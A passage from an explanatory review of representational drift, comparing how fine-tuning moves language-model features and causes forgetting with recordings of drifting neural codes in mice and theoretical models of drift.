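In this identity, z and δ are specific to the input whose answer is in question, so the calculation does not include how the representations of unrelated maths problems move.

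Wu derives a similar limit for a whole task, with loss defined as the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. If D is the root-mean-square drift on the task's own inputs and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the output layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, the average loss changes by at most √2 · ‖A‖ · D. Little drift on a task's inputs therefore guarantees little forgetting of that task, but large drift may or may not cause forgetting.

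### What each method learned and forgot

Wu tested each language on 64 held-out words. The last three rows of the table compare the change in loss on the six earlier tasks with drift on those tasks' inputs and drift on maths problems. For the earlier tasks, the change in loss and the drift are both measured from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned the task.

| | Shared adapter | Merged adapters | Memory |
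|---|---|---|---|
| Correct just after learning, all seven tasks | 76% | 75% | 63% |
| Correct at the end, all seven tasks | 66% | 69% | 57% |
| Rise in loss on earlier tasks | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Drift on earlier tasks' inputs | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Drift on maths problems | 97% | 64% | 26% |

The memory changed the features of maths problems least, but it led to as much forgetting as the shared adapter, measured by loss. Training on later tasks had rewritten rows of the memory that earlier tasks also used, including rows for the fixed wording of the prompts. By layer 9, the representations of inputs from earlier tasks had drifted by 31%, compared with 4% for maths problems.

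Average accuracy on the six earlier tasks fell by 7 points with the memory and with merged adapters, and by 12 with the shared adapter. But the model had learned less with the memory, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Just after learning each language, it answered only 13 of 64 Northern Sami words and 6 of 64 Navajo words correctly, compared with about 31 and 23 with the adapter methods. It may have learned less because the memory had far fewer trainable parameters, about 16 million per task compared with 2.8 billion in an adapter.

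Across the 18 combinations of task and method, the rank correlation between drift on a task's own inputs and the rise in its loss was 0.85. Some of this correlation could arise because earlier tasks are followed by more training, which can increase both drift and forgetting. Comparing two methods on the same task avoids this problem, and in 14 of the 18 possible comparisons, the method with more drift also had the larger rise in loss.

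Wu found a correlation of 0.71 in a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, an older model without a built-in memory. The memory added for this experiment was a new table that started at zero. Training this table moved the maths features by only 5%, compared with 39% for merged adapters and 69% for the shared adapter, but loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.69 with it and by 0.46 with merged adapters. The merged adapters had more training data, so the comparison between methods is uneven.

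Each method ran with a single training seed in one task order, so small differences, such as 0.30 versus 0.31, are not meaningful. Wu also calculated the right token's lead only for the original and final models, and only for the first token of each answer. The results therefore don't show how much of the drift after learning pointed towards rival tokens.

### Fast changes in output and slow changes in features

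Wu measured drift only between tasks. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked outputs and features through a single, very long period of fine-tuning. They trained small transformers on an artificial language whose rules allow every symbol to be written in several interchangeable ways. They then deleted some of the rules (half of them in one version) and continued training on text that used only the remaining rules.

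The models soon stopped writing with the deleted rules, but their features still represented the deleted and remaining ways of writing a symbol as equivalent for a long time. When a deleted form appeared earlier in a text, the models could still use it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. The old forms disappeared from the output after a time proportional to 1/η, and from the features after a time proportional to 1/η². The rule for adding steps explains such a difference, since steps of length η reach a distance s in s/η steps if they all point the same way and in (s/η)² steps if they are at right angles to one another.

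Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise that builds up in the weight updates. A pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented the loss, and weight decay made it happen sooner. The reduced grammar contained no new rules, so this drift did not come from learning any. The group found a similar separation in a model that they trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

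### New facts that resemble old ones

Ordinary fine-tuning can also disturb facts that do not appear in the new data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it could not. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known beforehand rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy ended at 96%. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model previously answered correctly.

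Self-distillation prevented most of this loss. Like LwF, it penalizes differences between the model's token probabilities on the training text and those of an earlier copy, which in this case was saved after a single pass through known facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 91%, and the model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty. With EWC, LoRA and two other methods that limit changes to the weights, held-out accuracy ended between 80% and 83%.

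To study the cause, the group invented 10,000 places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. During training, the group tracked the features of real places at the model's middle layer. The cosine distance from the original features reached about 11% when the invented places had realistic names and about 5% when they had random codes. Self-distillation reduced the 11% to about 5%. These percentages are not on the same scale as Wu's. If the feature vectors keep the same length, a cosine distance of 0.11 corresponds to a relative drift of √(2 × 0.11), or 47%, and 0.05 corresponds to 32%.

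Forgetting increased with the similarity between the new names' features and those of real cities in the original model:

| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two name pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One name piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

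Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a single matrix turns a subject's features k into the vector that the output layer reads. If one training step teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the vector for Milan moves by

δ = η · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩ · (A_Greece − Ā),

where Ā is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities the model gave before the step. The more similar the two places' features are, the further Milan's vector moves towards the output vector for Greece. By the margin identity, such a movement usually reduces Italy's lead over Greece.

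This account holds the subjects' features k fixed, so it doesn't involve the middle-layer drift. That drift may be another effect of the same interference rather than the cause of the errors. Self-distillation can't show which is right, because it acts on the outputs and reduces both the drift and the errors. In a follow-up test, restricting the penalty to the earlier copy's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as covering the whole vocabulary, while 76 random tokens gave no protection. Evidently it was enough to preserve the relative probabilities of the plausible answers.

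### More movement with less forgetting

Only some directions of feature movement harm a prediction, so a training method could move features further and still cause less forgetting. Nam (2026), in *DLLM-JEPA*, reports a possible case in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens. The method adds a second objective to ordinary fine-tuning. The model receives a text with 20% of its tokens hidden and must predict the average features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes when 70% are hidden.

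Nam fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics and measured drift on Wikipedia text. With the added objective and the main training settings, the features moved 1.36 times as far as under ordinary fine-tuning. The objective still reduced the rise in loss on other Wikipedia text, by 43% to 58% across three fine-tuning tasks. It increased drift only on the mathematics task; the ratios for the other two were 0.94 and 0.99. A second model, Dream-7B, also drifted further on mathematics, 1.28 times as far as under ordinary fine-tuning.

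The largest ratio, 3.6, is weak evidence about forgetting. It came from gentler settings, where the loss on Wikipedia text fell slightly with either method, by 0.0017 with the added objective and 0.0004 without it, in a single run each.

Among runs of the same method, those with more drift still tended to forget more. The correlation was 0.94 over ten ordinary runs and 0.75 over ten with the added objective, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together with Wu's results, this suggests that the size of drift predicts forgetting better within one training method than between methods. Nam attributes the reduced forgetting to a change in the direction of drift but did not measure how much of the drift was along differences between output vectors.

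### When the output vectors change

Wu's identity requires a fixed output layer. If training also changes the difference between two output vectors by Δa, and the constants stay the same, the new lead is

m′ = m + ⟨a, δ⟩ + ⟨Δa, z + δ⟩.

The last term can reverse a prediction even if the features have not moved. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that changes in the output vectors of tokens missing from the new data can cause much of the forgetting.

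One study continued training six language models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured their loss on English and code. It repeated the training with different groups of weights frozen. Freezing the output-layer weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, without impairing the learning of Korean. Most of these weights belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the Korean text. Freezing an equal number of weights in the layers below removed only 0.4% to 12% of the forgetting in the same five models. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at its chosen learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

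The loss and the optimiser together cause this. When a token never appears in the new text, every step pushes its output vector slightly away from the current features, and nothing pushes it back. The same happens to old classes in an image network.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, enlarges these tiny pushes. It divides each weight's average recent gradient by s + ε, where s is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a gradient always has the same sign, its average is about as large as s, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate even when s is small, provided s is much larger than ε. With s = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 83% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.05%.

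Han and colleagues raised ε this way for the output layer only. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the models generally learned Korean as well as before. In one model, the benefit varied widely between seeds.

Where forgetting occurred depended on the data. When the group fine-tuned two of the models on English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, freezing the output layer reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the feed-forward parts of the layers below reduced it by 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but also impaired learning somewhat.

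LoRA training normally leaves the output layer frozen, as Wu's did. When Han and colleagues trained it alongside the adapters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, loss on old material rose by 2.82 instead of 0.12. Raising ε removed 91% of that forgetting.

The output vectors of absent tokens moved largely in a common direction during training, but subtracting this shared movement afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing the rest of their movement instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, which suggests that the remaining movement had partly compensated for the shared movement. These edits used no old text, and fitting a new output layer to old text might reverse more of the forgetting.

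## Drift in brains and in models of brains

In the language models above, drift usually came with forgetting. Neuroscientists study drift in the narrow sense, in animals whose behaviour stays stable. Their recordings raise the question of whether artificial networks should drift too.

### Recordings from mice

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The colour of the walls at the start, white or black, determined which turn earned a reward. The group imaged the same neurons for about a month, while the mice performed the task almost perfectly. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps turn what an animal sees into action. The group fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity on one day from the mouse's position,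 running and type of trial, then tested the model on other days. Only about 7% of the neurons kept a consistent relationship to the task over gaps of 10 to 20 days.

The mice seem to have needed this region for the task. When the researchers silenced it in a separate group of mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance, although silencing may also have affected neighbouring areas.

Some of the code persisted, and a linear decoder fitted on one day could still tell the two types of trial apart on later days, though less and less accurately. This worked because neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5% switched to the opposite preference. A neuron that switches preference harms a fixed readout more than one that falls silent, because it pushes the readout toward the wrong answer. Decoding also improved with the number of neurons, so a brain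 region that receives input from many more neurons might need only a slowly changing readout.

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found more complete drift in the piriform cortex, where many researchers had thought the brain identifies smells. They used implanted electrodes to follow 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. The strength of the neurons' responses to a set of odours on one day explained 52% of the variation in their responses eight days later, but only 8% after 32 days. The accuracy of a classifier that used the first 200 milliseconds of activity after a sniff fell from 74% to 33%, where guessing would give 25%.

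These mice only had to smell the odours, so there was no performance to measure. In a further experiment, the group paired one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept trying to escape from that odour, while the neurons' response to it drifted about as fast as their response to neutral odours, at roughly one degree a day. The experiment does not show that this stable behaviour depended on the piriform cortex.

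Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of the cortex while six mice walked around a figure-8 maze. Over 47 days, the correlation between activity patterns fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones. Removing the effect of measured changes in behaviour slowed the estimated decay only slightly. A robotic headstage guided the mice along a set route and rewards arrived automatically, so the experiment tested walking rather than memory. The reward moved to the other side of the maze for the last four sessions.

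The two recordings differ in how easily another brain region could keep reading the code. Peters and colleagues found that drift in the maze was consistent with a rotation, which preserves the relative layout of the places. A single correction could then realign the whole readout, as with the rotated pianos and guitars. In the piriform cortex, the layout of the odours also changed, and after a month it was nearly as different as if the researchers had shuffled the odours' labels. A region reading that code would have to relearn each odour separately.

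Some neural codes hardly drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over months in the bulb, which sends input to the piriform cortex. Van der Veldt and colleagues list other stable codes, including those in bats flying fixed routes and in monkey neurons that respond to faces.

An animal also never receives the same input twice, because it chooses where to look and how to sniff. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, gradual changes in how an animal samples a visual scene can produce patterns that look like drift without rewiring.

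### Turnover, learning and maintenance

Van der Veldt and colleagues propose that drift in brains comes from two processes, synaptic turnover and learning-related plasticity. Synapses, the connections between neurons, keep forming and disappearing even when the animal learns nothing. This turnover alone would gradually return the network to its untrained state and erase what it had learned. Performance stays stable, so learning-related plasticity must be repairing the damage. The repair restores the behaviour but not necessarily the original connections, and the neurons' responses change slightly each time.

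Learning something new could add to this drift in two ways. It might change old responses only in directions that do not affect old behaviour, so that the brain has nothing to correct. Or it might interfere with old behaviour, and the brain would have to correct the interference continually. Van der Veldt and colleagues suspect that drift often reflects this "active maintenance".

They also suggest that drift accumulates from one brain region to the next, because each region adds its own changes to those it inherits. They conclude from earlier recordings that drift is slowest in regions close to the senses or to movement and fastest in the hippocampus, which lies deep in the network and supports recent memories. The later recordings by Peters and colleagues don't fit this pattern well. Visual, motor, touch-related and retrosplenial cortex all lost similarity at nearly the same rate, although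 van der Veldt and colleagues group retrosplenial cortex with the fast-drifting regions. When one region changed unusually much in a session, the others tended to as well, which suggests a shared influence.

Experience may speed up drift in some brain regions and slow it in others. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite recordings in which repeated visits to the same environment sped up drift in the hippocampus, as they would expect if each visit acted like another round of training. But when Schoonover and colleagues presented odours every day, responses to them drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar odours. The difference disappeared once daily exposure stopped.

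For artificial networks, van der Veldt and colleagues sort continual-learning methods by whether they leave room for drift:

| Method | Relation to drift |
|---|---|
| Separate parts of the network for each task; penalties on weight changes, such as EWC | Counteract it |
| Updates restricted to directions that spare old tasks; replay; penalties on output changes, such as LwF | Allow it |
| Resetting some weights or adding noise to keep the network able to learn | Could produce it, if another method prevents forgetting |

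Si and Qin's results fit the first two rows, since their features kept moving under replay and hardly moved under a strong EWC penalty. Methods that restrict the direction of updates allow old features to drift only if they protect no more than the old outputs. Null-space projection aims to keep every layer's response to old inputs exactly fixed, which would prevent drift.

Van der Veldt and colleagues call drift a byproduct of a system that balances stability and plasticity well, and they see no obvious benefit for memory. They do not claim that drift makes any of these methods work.

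### Neuroscientists' tests on artificial networks

Nobody knows how later brain regions read a drifting code. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024), in *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework*, therefore built artificial networks in which they knew how later layers read the code, and applied the neuroscientists' analyses to them. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and learned six tasks in sequence. Each task had its own output layer and five classes of digits, Japanese characters or clothing.

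The group compared two ways to keep old behaviour stable. Ten networks used LwF, which lets the old output layers adjust as the features move. Ten others kept the old output layers fixed and allowed the features to move only in directions that don't change those layers' outputs. Accuracy on the first task stayed stable with both methods.

Both kinds of network also showed the signs of drift seen in brains. Single units changed which classes they responded to, and the most selective units changed most. The correlation between old and new responses fell with each new task. Classifiers fitted to the features at one stage did poorly at other stages, and worse the further apart the stages were. None of these analyses could reliably identify the method a network had used, so similar results from a brain cannot show whether its readout adapts.

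The classifiers' failure is surprising in the networks with fixed output layers, because the output layer is by design a readout that works at every stage. To see how the classifiers can still fail, suppose pianos start at (1, 3) and guitars at (−1, −3), and the output layer uses only the first number. A classifier trained to maximize the gap between the classes will have the weights (1, 3), so it relies mostly on the second number. If drift then moves pianos to (1, −3) and guitars to (−1, 3), the output layer still classifies both correctly. The classifier gets both wrong, because its score for pianos falls from 10 to −8 and its score for guitars rises from −10 to 8.

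One control by Schoonover and colleagues suggests that the piriform recordings do not contain an overlooked stable readout of this kind. In the example, a classifier fitted to both stages together would learn to rely on the first number. But when the group fitted their classifier to several days of recordings together, its accuracy on later days did not improve. However, they recorded only about 60 neurons per mouse, and a stable signal could be spread over many more.

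### Drift from input the network ignores

Anthes and colleagues' networks drifted while learning new tasks, but drift can also occur without a new task. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) studied networks that kept training on the same kind of data after they had finished learning.

The simplest network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W to give the output y = Wx. It trains with Oja's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together while keeping the weights from growing without limit:

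ΔW = η · y(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ,

where η is the step size. With m outputs, the network learns to represent the m directions in which its inputs vary most and to ignore the rest. Many weight matrices do this equally well, because rotating all the outputs together loses nothing.

Now split an input into the part the network represents, x_rel, and the part it ignores, x_ign. Once W is a perfect solution, the update becomes

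ΔW = η · W x_rel x_ignᵀ.

This is zero if either part is missing. An input that contains both still changes the weights slightly, even though the network has nothing left to learn. These changes average to zero, and later updates pull the weights back to a perfect solution, but not always to the same one. Over a long time, the outputs rotate.

Suppose inputs have n dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each represented direction and a much smaller variance λ in each ignored one. The rate of drift is then approximately

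η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8.

Doubling the variance of the ignored input makes drift four times as fast, and doubling the number of ignored dimensions makes it twice as fast. Simulations matched the formula closely. Pashakhanloo found the same dependence in a second network with a more biologically plausible learning rule and in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The constant was smaller in the autoencoder.

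Ignored input matters less in the fourth network, which learned from correct answers with weight decay. If the task uses k dimensions of the input, its drift is proportional to

k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2,

for a fixed k. The first two terms remain even when there is nothing to ignore. With three relevant dimensions, seven ignored ones and λ = 0.1, the ignored input adds only 7% to the drift. These formulas apply to linear networks, but in a small nonlinear network, more variance in the ignored input also made the features drift faster.

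Pashakhanloo compared this mechanism with random noise in the connections, a simple stand-in for synaptic turnover. The inputs were images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 20 numbers. Without noise in the connections, drift first rose with the number of outputs, then fell to zero at 20 outputs, where the network no longer ignored any part of the input. With strong noise, drift kept rising with the number of outputs. Experimenters could look for a similar difference in animals by varying the number of distracting odours.

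Van der Veldt and colleagues cite Pashakhanloo's work as evidence that learning new tasks speeds up drift, and contrast it with a study of mice in which visits to new environments slowed drift in the hippocampus. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Pashakhanloo's networks were never given a new task. The ignored input was always mixed in with the relevant input, and the paper explicitly excludes the case where the ignored input belongs to a separate context.

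Driscoll and colleagues tested the effect of new learning more directly by teaching two of their mice two more wall patterns each. Activity changed faster within the sessions that introduced a new pattern, but the rate of drift from day to day stayed about the same. With only two mice, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### An attempt to use drift

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Drift to Remember* that drift itself could reduce forgetting. Their method, DriftNet, adds noise during training so that the weights keep moving between different good solutions, and regularly saves a copy of the network. It groups the copies by how well they do on a small store of old examples, so that each group corresponds to a task. For each test image, it uses the group whose members agree most closely.

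On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, DriftNet reached 80.2%, compared with 84.3% for joint training and 19.2% for a "stable" baseline. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, DriftNet reached 41.8%, joint training 49.3% and the stable baseline 12.8%.

DriftNet's large lead over the baseline is weak evidence about the effect of drift, because the two methods also differ in what they store and how they retrieve it. The baseline kept only a fixed number of recent copies and could not choose the right ones for an image. DriftNet keeps its memory of old tasks in saved copies, which never change. Drift makes the copies within a group differ, so their disagreement can show that an image is unfamiliar.

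Tests with different amounts of noise isolate this contribution better. Training on batches of 16 images is already noisy, and adding more noise made no significant difference. With batches of 3,000, randomly switching off units during training raised accuracy from 51.9% to 60.4%. Variety among the copies therefore seems to help when training otherwise provides little of it, although switching off units can also improve a network in other ways. Du and colleagues caution that their results do not imply that drift plays the same role in brains.

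### Similar drift, different causes

The maze recordings by Driscoll and colleagues are good evidence that stable behaviour does not require a fixed code, because the mice performed well for weeks while most neurons in a brain region they needed for the task changed their responses. The recordings do not show that designers should make artificial networks drift, since animals may learn well despite drift rather than because of it.

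Similar drift in a brain and a model can have different causes. Learning new tasks, continued training on familiar data, and random changes in connections can each make responses stop resembling earlier ones while performance remains stable. Brains may combine all three, and they also have synaptic turnover, which ordinary artificial networks lack unless their designers add it.

To find out whether drift helps an animal learn, researchers would have to change the drift and then measure learning. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) took the first step in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*. While mice revisited familiar virtual environments, they inhibited granule cells, which send signals towards a part of the hippocampus called CA1. Drift in CA1 fell markedly, so it does not come only from random changes within CA1. But researchers also think that granule cells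 help animals tell similar experiences apart. If mice learned less well with these cells inhibited, either the loss of that ability or the reduced drift could be the cause.
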